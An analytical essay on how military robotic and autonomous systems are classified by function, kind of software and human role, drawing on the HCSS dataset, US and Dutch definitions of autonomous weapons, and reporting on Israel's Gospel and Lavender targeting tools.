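# Classifying military robotic and autonomous systems by domain, AI type and human-machine role

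## What robotic and autonomous systems are, and why militaries sort them

Robotic and autonomous systems (RAS) are uncrewed machines with a physical body and software that does part of their task without a human. Armed forces use them to carry supplies, clear mines, relay radio signals, watch borders, find targets and sometimes attack them. The class includes both a truck that drives itself along a supply route and a drone that hunts for enemy radars and destroys them. A commander or lawyer learns very little from hearing that a machine is a RAS, so planners and analysts divide the class further by what a system does, how its software decides, and what role it has alongside the people who work with it.

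All of that depends on a few basic words, and there is trouble with those already. No definition of RAS has international acceptance.

### Robot, automation, autonomy, AI

*The Military Applicability of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, by Torossian, Bekkers and colleagues, provides convenient definitions of "robot", "autonomy" and "RAS" that originated with the US military. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute, produced the study in 2019 to examine what such machines could do for the Royal Netherlands Army. It took the definitions from *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, which had copied them from a 2016 concept paper by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

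In this vocabulary, a robot is a powered machine that acts under the control of a person, a computer or both. It has at least a platform (the body), software and a power source. It does not have to make decisions, so a bomb-disposal machine that an engineer steers by joystick counts as a robot.

Autonomy, in the same vocabulary, is how much independence people grant a machine when they give it a task. A machine can therefore have more or less of it, and the amount can differ from one task to another. Torossian and colleagues give the example of a cargo drone, whose core task is to fly safely to a drop-off point, deliver the load intact and return home. That task splits into navigating and dropping off. The drone might navigate alone but need a person's approval to release the load, so whether it is autonomous depends on which part of the task is meant.

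Automation is harder to define, because the Dutch and American analysts do not define it separately; they describe autonomy as a spectrum of automation. The British Army distinguishes the two in the draft terminology of its own approach to RAS. An automated system responds to its sensors by following rules people set in advance, so anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. An autonomous system works out its own course of action. This contrast is useful, but the British definition of autonomy also includes machine learning and artificial intelligence, which conflates how much a machine does alone with the kind of software it runs. In practice, a weapon can be autonomous without AI. When the Pentagon updated its policy on autonomy in weapons, an official remarked that not all autonomous weapons would incorporate AI, as Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System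 Directive*. The Israeli Harpy could find and destroy radar emitters without help in the early 1990s, long before the current generation of machine learning.

The Congressional Research Service defines artificial intelligence (AI) as the ability of a computer system to do things that normally take human intelligence, such as seeing, recognising speech and making decisions. Machine learning is one way to achieve this, in which software improves from data or experience without anyone explicitly programming each response. The first definition of AI in US law, which Congress passed for fiscal year 2019, has five alternative parts and covers both systems that learn and systems that merely act rationally. In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Grand-Clément (2023) declined to define the term because no agreed definition exists and a prescriptive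 one could limit the discussion. A broad definition is more useful for sorting military systems because it leaves room to ask which kind of AI a machine has.

RAS combines the physical and the cognitive side. The American text covers systems with a robotic element, an autonomous element "or more commonly, both". The Dutch analysts Torossian and colleagues changed this to require both, add that the machine must be uncrewed, and explicitly exclude "bots", meaning programs that run on computers or networks and have no body. But they count a machine as having an "autonomous" element even if a remote operator controls it completely. That seems too broad, because the word "autonomous" then doesn't distinguish these systems from other robots. A machine whose software performs none of the task is a robot, and calling it anything more adds little.

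### Autonomous weapons are a small part of the class

Rademaker, Arkhipov-Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *Robotic and Autonomous Systems in a Military Context*, complain that talk of "killer robots" has narrowed the public's view of military robots to lethal force by highly autonomous machines. According to Torossian and colleagues, lethal autonomous weapons are only a small fraction of military robotic and autonomous systems (RAS). This is because the term covers only weapons that pick their own targets. It excludes unarmed machines that carry, dig, watch or relay signals, as well as armed drones whose pilots choose every target.

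The "small fraction" is a judgement, because the Dutch team sorted 299 systems by function but never counted how many were autonomous weapons. They also warned that secrecy may hide armed projects, and their data are from 2019. Since then, the war in Ukraine has made armed drones common. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. But it also says that a typical strike by one small piloted drone involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. Armed robots have multiplied much faster than weapons that choose their own targets. Russia's V2U drone is the most likely example of such a weapon, but accounts of it are inconsistent. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*,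 a legal analysis from July 2026, says it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved. The CSIS paper calls it fully autonomous immediately after denying that anyone has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform.

How small the fraction is also depends on the definition used. The US defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service notes that this includes weapons that a human supervisor can override. Its glossary reproduces the definition from Pentagon policy but lists it under "Automated Weapon System", an example of how inconsistently the terms are used. The Netherlands proposed a narrower working definition in the UN talks on conventional weapons. It also covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, according to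 criteria people set in advance, but only if the people who deploy them understand that no human can stop the attack after launch.

Adding an abort button therefore takes a weapon out of the Dutch category but not the American one, although the button does not change how the weapon finds its target. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much control the button gives the supervisor. The Dutch wording does not obviously distinguish a supervisor with ten seconds and a clear picture, who has some control, from one with half a second and a jammed radio link, who has almost none.

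The relation between RAS and autonomous weapons is not quite one of whole and part, either. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous functions on armed platforms with people on board. A self-aiming gun on a crewed ship can be an autonomous weapon without being a RAS at all. Applied to some simple cases, the definitions come out like this:

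| Case | RAS (HCSS) | Autonomous weapon (US) | Lethal autonomous weapon (Dutch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed supply vehicle that finds its own way | Yes | No | No |
| Drone that selects and attacks targets; an operator can abort | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same drone with no means of aborting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gun on a crewed ship that selects and fires; the crew can override it | No | Yes | No |
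| Program that recommends targets to an officer | No | No | No |

### Software without a body

A program that recommends targets doesn't fit any column of that table, yet much of the current argument about military AI concerns such programs. Grand-Clément identifies 18 military tasks for AI that come before anyone selects or engages a target, in command and control, information management, logistics and training. Much of this is work for decision-support systems, which inform or recommend a human decision but do not themselves act on the world. The British Army counts decision-support tools as RAS, and holds that looking only at the robots disregards the data, algorithms and networks that make them work. A Dutch analyst and a British officer may therefore mean different sets of systems by RAS.

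According to CSIS, the decisive element in a modern drone war is the software that coordinates the drones, which merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and may soon determine when and what to strike. The US definition of an autonomous weapon is "functional, not physical" because it depends on who or what selects the target. CSIS therefore wants the Pentagon to count as an autonomous weapon any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is a program that commands one.

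This argument is strong, but its weak point is a second formulation in the same paper, which would include any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a route planner or a maintenance scheduler, and the category would then no longer single out the choice of targets. Just Security more cautiously argues that the existing US definitions should be clarified rather than replaced, but concedes that individual weapons may become parts of a connected mesh and that most of the autonomy may then be outside the weapons themselves.

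Requiring a RAS to have a body makes sense in a study of which machines an army should buy, but it helps little in working out what chose a target. It seems least confusing to keep "RAS" for machines with bodies and give the software its own name, as long as readers don't assume that software outside the category plays no part in killing.

### What the sorting is for

Some of these disagreements disappear once the purpose of the categories is clear, and buyers can manage with crude ones. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon gave a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems the job of coordinating investment in autonomy, and a Senate committee proposed a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command" with its own budget line, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. (The Pentagon's own version, an Autonomous Warfare Command, was still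 taking shape two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it, when the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.) For these purposes "uncrewed or not" mostly suffices, because it determines which budget pays. The US Army's list of what it wants to field by fiscal year 2028 includes breaching systems (a task), combat vehicles (a type of platform) and "manned-unmanned teaming" (a relation between machines and people). Mixing these kinds of category makes the list a poor taxonomy, but it is probably adequate for deciding what to buy.

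Writers of doctrine care about where a system fits in an operation, so the British Army separates operational RAS, which directly affect the battlefield in real time, from mission-support RAS. Testers need to know whether the system they tested is still the same one in the field, and a category such as "transport" doesn't help them certify a robot whose software may change. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, West, Keene and colleagues say they want units to update a robot's software within 24 to 48 hours of seeing something new, either by editing a written rule or by retraining a model on fresh images. They recognise that this makes certification harder, and they want rules that let authorised units make limited changes.

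Legal reviewers often start by sorting systems into weapons and non-weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 Pentagon memo on counter-drone equipment that exempts passive sensors from extensive legal review. Arms-control negotiators need a definition that rival governments will all accept, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) still found none in international use for lethal autonomous weapons. Researchers who want to count and compare systems need categories that cover every system and mean the same thing in every country.

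One scheme can hardly serve all these purposes. A buyer can tolerate overlapping categories, but in a treaty they would let each party pick whichever one suits it. Once a label has consequences, it also changes how people behave. Just Security, for example, predicts that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win procurement contracts.

### Three questions about one supply vehicle

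Suppose an army has an uncrewed vehicle that carries food, water and ammunition to soldiers at the front.

Military systems can be sorted by what they do. A robotic vehicle that moves goods is non-kinetic, meaning that it provides its service without physical force. If the army bolts a remote machine gun to the roof, the vehicle gains a kinetic use, though its wheels and driving software stay the same. Analysts sometimes call a system's use its "domain", which is confusing because the word more often means the operating environment: land, sea, air, space or cyberspace. Torossian and colleagues use it in both senses.

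A robotic vehicle may use rules-based AI, in which engineers write the rules for its decisions, such as "stop if anything stands within five metres". Or it may use machine-learning AI, in which engineers fit the software to thousands of pictures of tracks and ditches until it can tell them apart. An observer might see no difference between the two on a dry road in daylight.

A system can also be classified by its role alongside people. A vehicle that follows a route set by a soldier is a tool. Some writers would call it a teammate if it detects that the squad has moved, proposes a new meeting point, and adjusts to the soldiers as they adjust to it. Whether any existing machine qualifies as a teammate is contested.

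Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The vehicle could be merely a tool whether it runs on written rules or a trained network, and whether or not it carries the gun. How much it does without a person is a separate question, and the answer can differ between driving and shooting. These distinctions developed in separate literatures, and nobody designed them to fit together.

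They also describe different kinds of things. The type of software is a property of the machine, or more precisely of the version installed at the time, and an engineer could identify it in a workshop. The vehicle's function and its role alongside people depend heavily on how it is used. West and colleagues describe a ground vehicle that could switch from intercepting enemy signals to hauling supplies when its crew swaps the sensor and power modules, so a permanent label for its function would sometimes be wrong.

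The difference between what a machine can do and how it is used matters more for weapons. Anduril, an American defence company, says its Altius drone can execute a whole mission by itself, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final call on each target. Just Security concludes that the drone could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one. Defining autonomy as independence that humans *grant* suggests classifying the drone by its use. The US definition of an autonomous weapon is based on what the system *can* do, although Just Security reads it as requiring that the weapon be both able and authorised to act alone. Read literally, the US definition may make the Altius an autonomous weapon even while a person approves every strike. On Just Security's reading it is not one, but to the extent that the restraint lies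 in operating procedure, a commander could make it one by changing an order.

Classifying a system by how it is used also requires evidence of that use, which is often poor. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that hunted supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator. Some analysts interpreted this as fully autonomous attack. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Taking a Kargu-2 apart would show what it can do, but not which mode its crew chose in Libya.

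## Kinetic and non-kinetic: sorting by what the system does

The Kargu-2 is easier to classify by its effect than many other systems are. It destroys things by exploding beside them, so it is kinetic whichever mode its crew chose in Libya.

"Domain" can mean a system's operating environment or the kind of effect it has, and one does not determine the other. A camera drone and a missile drone both fly, but only the missile drone is kinetic. A tracked robot with a machine gun is also kinetic, though it operates on the ground. People arranging radio links, fuel or airspace need to know the environment, but it reveals little about who might get hurt. This is easiest to forget in cyberspace, where actions can also have physical effects.

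### Where the line runs

A kinetic system, such as a missile or gun, produces its effect by physical force. A non-kinetic system performs tasks such as surveillance, transport, jamming or planning without using physical force to produce its effect.

A system is kinetic only if the physical force comes from the system itself, acts on the person or thing the system is meant to affect, and is the means of harming, breaking or stopping that target. Physical force alone is too broad a test, because a supply truck uses it to move a tonne of ammunition and nobody calls the truck kinetic. The truck fails the narrower test because its purpose is delivery. It is still non-kinetic if it runs over a soldier in the dark, since the label describes the intended means, not accidents.

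A robot that blows up a mine meets the test for a kinetic system, although Torossian and colleagues classify mine clearance and demolition as support. It seems better to accept that some engineering work is kinetic than to redefine "kinetic" to mean "combat".

"Kinetic" describes the means a system uses, "lethal" describes the result, and "armed" describes what the system carries. "Kinetic" is often used as a euphemism for "lethal", but a rubber bullet is kinetic and is intended not to kill. A jammer that disables an air traffic system applies no physical force, yet it could kill everyone aboard an aircraft. An armed drone may take photographs for its whole service life and never fire a weapon.

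Both kinetic and non-kinetic systems can be offensive or defensive. A missile that shoots down another missile is kinetic and defensive, while wiping an enemy's servers is non-kinetic and offensive. Torossian and colleagues call force defensive when it responds to "a clear and present danger" to the system or to something it protects, and offensive when the aim is to kill, incapacitate or destroy, with or without provocation. On these definitions, the same gun could be defensive or offensive depending on how it is used.

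### Four functions instead of two

The Dutch scheme has four broad functions, each with subdivisions, which together are meant to cover every military use of RAS. A third level, for detailed tasks such as aerial refuelling or rubbish collection, is open-ended because robots may take on jobs that no person does now. The counts below describe the systems the Hague analysts had found by March 2019.

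| Function | Systems | Second level, with number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Service and support | 126 | Transport and supply (63), engineering (51), communication (44), maintenance and medical care (30) |
| Information and intelligence | 224 | Monitoring, surveillance and reconnaissance (179), target acquisition and battle damage assessment (120), cyber and signals intelligence (64) |
| Defensive use of force | 85 | Defence of a point or object (55), escort (39), defence of an area, perimeter or border (35) |
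| Offensive use of force | 69 | Lethal (65), non-lethal or less-lethal (6) |

The four functions differ in how much they rely on civilian technology, which is useful for a buyer to know. Civilian industry largely drives the technology and certification rules for support robots, so an army can adapt what already exists. Offensive systems have almost no civilian equivalents, so armed forces have to settle the technical, legal and ethical questions themselves.

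The table is an outdated and incomplete count of military systems. About 90 percent of the entries came from a dataset on autonomy in weapon systems by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and the Hague team left out maritime, retired and cancelled systems. A system can also have more than one label, since a robot that patrols a fence may also carry a gun. The four functions have 504 labels (126 + 224 + 85 + 69) across 299 systems, an average of about 1.7 per system. At the second level, the average is about 2.5. At least ten of the defensive systems must also have an information label, because those two functions have 309 labels in total, ten more than the number of systems.

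This table therefore doesn't give the share of kinetic systems. The 224 information systems are three quarters of the total, but some of them also use force. Between 85 and 154 systems have a force label, or 28 to 52 percent of the dataset, depending on how many offensive systems are also defensive. Torossian and colleagues write that use of force had the fewest systems. This is true of each force category separately, but it can't be confirmed from the published totals for the two combined, which could include as many as 154 systems, more than the 126 in support.

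The force labels don't quite match "kinetic" either. Participants in a workshop for the study put electronic countermeasures under defensive force, although jamming uses no physical force. The paper's example, an Israeli ground vehicle called Loyal Partner, eliminates threats by "forceful methods", which is not obviously an electronic countermeasure. Participants put deceiving the enemy under information and intelligence, with the example of Israel's Project Hyena, whose light platforms imitate the sounds and signatures of real tanks. But they put a robot that draws enemy fire away from soldiers under defensive force. Decoys therefore appear under both force and intelligence, and the support and intelligence categories only roughly match "non-kinetic".

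Some entries may not belong in the dataset. One of the paper's two named examples of defensive force is Otomatic, an Italian anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. Its crew sat inside, so it does not meet the paper's requirement that a RAS be unmanned. The other example, the Norwegian air defence system NASAMS, is more arguable, because its launchers are unoccupied but soldiers operate them from a separate control post. If "system" means the launcher, NASAMS qualifies, but so does any missile battery that soldiers fire by remote control. Such systems were probably included because SIPRI was tracking autonomy in weapons, which crewed weapons can also have. It is unclear how many of the 299 entries are similar, so the total is better treated as approximate.

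### Cases near the line

A drone that broadcasts radio noise to drown out the link between an enemy drone and its pilot is non-kinetic, because it applies no force. The enemy drone may still fall on someone. If the operator jams it to make it crash into a fuel depot, the intended effect is an explosion, and the jammer counts as non-kinetic only because gravity and the enemy drone supply the force.

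Cyber operations can raise the same difficulty more sharply. Stuxnet, a malicious program that investigators uncovered in 2010, made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant spin at speeds that damaged them. Its means were non-kinetic, because the code exerted no force of its own, but its effect was physical damage.

A surveillance drone can shine a laser on a building so that a bomb from another aircraft homes in on the reflection. The drone is non-kinetic and the bomb is kinetic, but the bomb may well miss without the drone. Target acquisition and damage assessment accounted for 120 of the 299 systems in the Dutch dataset, so a good part of the non-kinetic category directly supports strikes. Palantir's Titan, a truck that processes sensor data to help the US Army find targets, does too. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the different systems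 called military AI, groups Titan with software that recommends targets rather than with weapons.

Munitions with non-kinetic payloads pose the opposite problem, because the vehicle looks like a weapon but its effect doesn't come from impact or blast. A bomb casing can scatter leaflets, and an air-launched decoy can jam radars. In 1999 NATO aircraft dropped carbon filaments on Serbia's power grid, which caused short circuits. Other designs use a pulse of microwaves to burn out electronics. Classifying these munitions by payload makes the most sense, and by that rule the leaflet bomb is plainly non-kinetic. The microwave weapon is less clear. It does physical damage with energy alone, as does a laser that melts a hole in a drone's casing, though the damage to a circuit is on a smaller scale. If the laser is classed as kinetic, there needs to be a reason not to class the microwave weapon the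 same way.

### What the law calls an attack

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Firing an interceptor missile is therefore legally an attack, even if its purpose is defensive.

Most lawyers judge violence by its consequences and not only by its means. The Tallinn Manual, a guide that international lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, treats a cyber operation as an attack if its authors could reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Lawyers disagree about operations that disable something without breaking it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers that disabling a computer network can be enough. On this approach the cases come out as follows:

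| Case | Does the system itself apply physical force? | Is there an attack in law? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that jams a radio link | No | Usually not, unless injury or damage is the expected result |
| Program that wrecks machinery | No | Yes, on the usual reading |
| Drone that marks a building for a bomber | No | The strike is one, and the marking contributes to it |
| Leaflet bomb | No | No |
| Carbon filaments on a power grid | Hardly | Lawyers disagree if the only result is lost power |
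| Interceptor missile | Yes | Yes |

The legal test is more useful for the middle rows, where "non-kinetic" is accurate but obscures the damage. It is harder to apply in advance because it requires predicting consequences. A buyer can see that a drone carries a jammer, but not which aircraft will crash when someone switches it on.

The law also applies before a weapon is fired. People who plan or decide on an attack have to do what is feasible to verify that the target is military. Software that helps decide what to strike is therefore legally relevant, even though it has no body and fires nothing.

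### Gospel and Lavender

The best-documented examples of such software are two Israeli programs for choosing targets in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures, and Lavender rates people. Both are non-kinetic decision-support systems.

The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged Gospel. In November 2023 its spokesperson described automatic tools that "produce targets at a fast pace", and a senior intelligence official claimed they allowed precise strikes with minimal harm to non-combatants. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an Israeli investigation published that month by +972 Magazine, gave a more critical account, drawing on seven current and former members of the intelligence community. One former officer said a human eye "will go over the targets before each attack" but need not spend much time on them. A source in the army's targeting division said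 the staff felt judged by how many targets they generated.

Critics and the military agree that AI has sped up target production. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the division's AI produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas people had once produced about 50 a year. By the military's count, it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. That is roughly 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. The number that came from Gospel is not public. In a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, two people familiar with the operation said that the military used AI to refill its target bank, which allowed the campaign to continue without interruption.

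Lavender is more contested. Six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war told +972 Magazine (*‘Lavender’*, 2024) that the program rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred the probable method from a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Developers start with data on people the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group. The algorithm finds characteristics these people share and scores everyone else by resemblance. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target. This is "positive unlabeled learning", in which the training data contain known or suspected members but no confirmed civilians.

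Resembling a known militant can be weak evidence of being one. A book by Unit 8200's commander suggests using features such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A source who worked with the data scientists said that the training data included civil defence workers, which would have made the software more likely to flag others like them. People can check a sample of the results by hand, and the army reportedly did, so Human Rights Watch goes a little too far in saying that such a method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork".

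The officers said that analysts checked several hundred of Lavender's selections about two weeks into the war and judged 90 percent of them correct. The army then authorised sweeping use of Lavender against junior militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, before an assessment of the expected civilian casualties. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. At its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people.

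Multiplying these figures gives an unreliable estimate of 3,700 people wrongly marked by Lavender. Being on the list did not necessarily lead to a strike, so this is also not an estimate of people wrongly attacked. The 90 percent figure came from a sample taken at one time, and the same officer said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. A lower threshold adds people who resemble known militants less, so the error rate among them was probably higher. It is also unclear how the analysts decided which selections were correct.

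The Israeli military (IDF) rejects much of this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians in each case.

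The denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, which described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the military first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The claims about verification are easier to reconcile, because the IDF is describing its rules while the officers are describing what they did, and an army can require an independent examination even if its officers spend only 20 seconds on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis, finds the two accounts partly compatible and argues that the main question is what people do after the machine's initial analysis.

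Outsiders can't settle that question. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty ban on autonomous weapons, says that Lavender and Gospel are not such weapons, and that it could not document when and where the military used them or what other intelligence it used with them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, argues that nobody can fully test the reported claims without access to the Israeli systems, though its author thinks the evidence points to speed mattering more than accuracy. The evidence for Gospel's existence and pace comes from official statements, and the evidence for a tool much like Lavender comes from an Israeli officer's presentation. The figures of 20 seconds and 37,000 come from anonymous testimony.

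### Should non-kinetic systems get less scrutiny?

It is natural to think that a system which applies no force needs less checking than one that does, and US policy partly reflects this by sparing some weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment from senior review. Spelled out, the argument goes something like this:

1. The scrutiny a system gets should be in proportion to the harm it can do.
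2. Serious harm in war comes from physical force.
3. A non-kinetic system applies no physical force.
4. If its output leads someone else to use force, scrutiny of that person's decision and weapon covers the harm.

So non-kinetic systems need less scrutiny than kinetic ones.

The third premise is true by definition, and the first is reasonable. The second has to be weakened because Stuxnet caused physical damage even though it supplied only instructions. A defender of the argument can accommodate this by making an exception for systems that use other machines to harm those machines' owners.

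The argument depends most on the fourth premise, and Lavender is the obvious objection to it. If the officers' account is right, the person approving the strike added almost nothing. One of them said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Anyone scrutinising his decision would have examined 20 seconds of listening to a voice, when the judgement that mattered had already taken place in the software. Wood and colleagues make the related point that target-nominating software lets people hand over the decision about who might die, in a way that software for sorting intelligence usually does not. A fault in the scoring can also affect every strike that draws on the list, whereas a fault in one missile spoils only one strike.

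A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that the failure, if it happened, was in the orders. Commanders accepted a 10 percent error rate, lowered the threshold and stopped asking for reasons, all of which they could have done with a card index. On this view, they needed stricter rules for attacks, not a review of a database. Requiring the scrutiny due to a weapon for everything that contributes to a strike would also mean applying it to weather forecasts and engine maintenance schedules.

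The point about weather forecasts seems right, but the card index is less convincing. According to +972's sources, the old procedure for approving a human target was slow and suited a few dozen senior commanders, and the army turned to automation because it wanted to list tens of thousands of junior ones. Although the software didn't give that order, it made the order practical to carry out. It also made errors harder to catch. Human Rights Watch says that nobody can check how the machine-learning tools reach their results, and an officer who sees only a score has little basis for challenging it. Automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much, makes a challenge even less likely.

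Unlike a weather forecast, Lavender's output singles out someone to attack. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, and Human Rights Watch objects that a suspicion score reverses that presumption. If officers act on the score without enough scrutiny and civilians die, the attackers may have broken the law even though the software is not a weapon. A better guide to scrutiny than "kinetic" would be how directly a system's output picks out a target and how much independent judgement comes between that output and the use of force. A supply truck raises little concern on either count, but someone still needs to test its brakes, which is a different kind of scrutiny and not necessarily a smaller amount.

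If the IDF's account is accurate, analysts verified each target and the fourth premise held in Gaza. But an army could only know that by checking what the analysts did with the software's output, which already means scrutinising a non-kinetic system closely.

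## Rules-based and machine-learning AI: sorting by how the software decides

A reviewer of software like Lavender needs to know how it turns data into a score. In rules-based AI, people write the decision rules, so a reviewer can begin by reading them. In machine-learning AI, people supply data or a simulator, and a training program fits the rules to it. The reviewer also has to find out what the data contained, as Human Rights Watch tried to do with Lavender.

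### One radar track, judged two ways

Suppose a warship's radar is tracking an object, and software has to decide whether the object is a missile attacking the ship. The radar measures the object's speed, its altitude, and how many degrees its heading is off a course straight for the ship. The numbers in this example are invented.

An engineer might write a rule that treats an object as a missile only if it is flying faster than 250 metres per second, below 100 metres, and less than 10 degrees off a course for the ship.

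Alternatively, a team could collect 10,000 old tracks that people have labelled "missile" or "not a missile". A training program then adjusts the weights in a formula until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. Suppose it arrives at this:

score = 0.04 × speed − 0.03 × height − 0.2 × degrees off course − 6

The formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) converts the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50 percent. The team decides to treat anything at 90 percent or above as a missile.

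| Track | Speed (m/s) | Height (m) | Degrees off course | Written rule | Fitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile skimming the sea | 290 | 15 | 3 | Missile | Missile (99%) |
| Slower missile skimming the sea | 240 | 15 | 2 | Not a missile: wrong | Missile (94%) |
| Friendly jet returning low | 260 | 80 | 4 | Missile: wrong | Not a missile (77%) |
| Friendly jet on a very fast pass | 400 | 250 | 0 | Not a missile | Missile (92%): wrong |
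| Missile diving from high altitude | 900 | 15,000 | 1 | Not a missile: wrong | Not a missile (about 0%): wrong |

The written rule misses the slower missile because its speed of 240 is below the threshold of 250, however low or directly it flies. In the classifier, a low height and a direct course can make up for a lower speed. The missile's score is 9.6 − 0.45 − 0.4 − 6 = 2.75, which gives a probability of about 94 percent.

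The same flexibility causes the classifier's error on the very fast jet. At 400 metres per second, speed adds 16 to the score, enough to outweigh the height. If the old tracks included no friendly aircraft flying like that, training would not have corrected the mistake. The crew also cannot tell from the 92 percent output that the track is unlike anything in the data.

Both methods miss the diving missile, because the engineer assumed that missiles skim the sea, and the training data contained only missiles that did. The engineer has to think of this case before adding a rule for fast, steep descents. The team with the classifier needs examples of diving missiles to refit the formula. Refitting changes the formula's output for every other track too, so the team has to recheck the cases the formula used to get right. With only one weight for height, the formula would probably struggle with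 both kinds of missile, and a more flexible model would have many more weights to inspect.

These five tracks illustrate errors, so they don't show which method is better overall. That would depend on how often each kind of track turns up and how serious each mistake is.

### When writing the rules stops working

Rules-based software can be much more elaborate than a list of thresholds. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI study (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), starts with the landmine, which in effect follows one if–then rule: detonate if the weight on it is within a certain range. More advanced control software has a model of how the world works, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is, and a planner that searches for actions leading to good outcomes. The study's example is the Meteor air-to-air missile, which works out the quickest and most energy-efficient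 route to a target chosen in advance. Although no person specified that route, the missile's guidance is still rules-based if people wrote the model, the measure and the search procedure.

This approach fails when people can't describe the task precisely enough. An engineer can state how fast a missile flies, but could hardly list the pixel patterns that make up a tank seen from any angle, half hidden by trees, in rain. It is easier to collect pictures of tanks and let a training program find the patterns. Decision-support systems relied on intricate decision trees in the 1970s, but according to Wood and colleagues, their developers have since also moved from writing rules towards training on data.

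In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen described machine learning in weapons as still experimental. That description is out of date because South Korea has since certified a missile whose makers say it uses deep learning.

### The three types attributed to NATO

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, attribute to NATO a scheme with three types of AI. Preprogrammed systems, such as guided torpedoes and military planning software, search for solutions and follow instructions that people wrote. They usually behave deterministically, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, which makes them easier to control. Learned systems use historical data to make decisions about cases they have not met before, and people can control them in advance by choosing the training examples. Finally, some systems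 use computational models of their social surroundings to understand and interact with them. van Diggelen and colleagues give self-driving supply vehicles and highly autonomous drones as early examples, and consider this type the least predictable and the hardest to control.

The scheme separates preprogrammed from learned systems by where their decision rules came from, but it defines the social type by what the software represents. A supply truck could predict a pedestrian's path with a written rule, such as assuming that he will keep walking at the same speed, or with a network trained on street video. Either way, it has a model of the people around it, so a truck using the written rule could be both preprogrammed and social.

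The social type also involves the system's role alongside people, since a machine could hardly adapt to a squad without some representation of what the soldiers are doing. But social surroundings also include bystanders and enemies, and a truck that predicts pedestrians' movements to avoid them is not their teammate. The examples don't fit the definition very well either, because a drone could patrol an empty stretch of sea with a high degree of autonomy and no model of anybody. It seems clearer to classify software as written or learned, and to treat social modelling as part of the human-machine role.

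### What a system learned from

The radar classifier is an example of supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answers. South Korea's Cheongeom, a helicopter-launched anti-tank missile, is probably another example. Udoshi, in *South Korea completes development of Cheongeom ATGM*, reported the procurement agency's claim that the missile has "deep learning of over 800,000 frames of target images". Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The agency says this allows the missile to lock on to stationary targets in an emergency without the operator's intervention. It is unclear what counts as an emergency, or whether the operator has already picked the target before the missile locks on.

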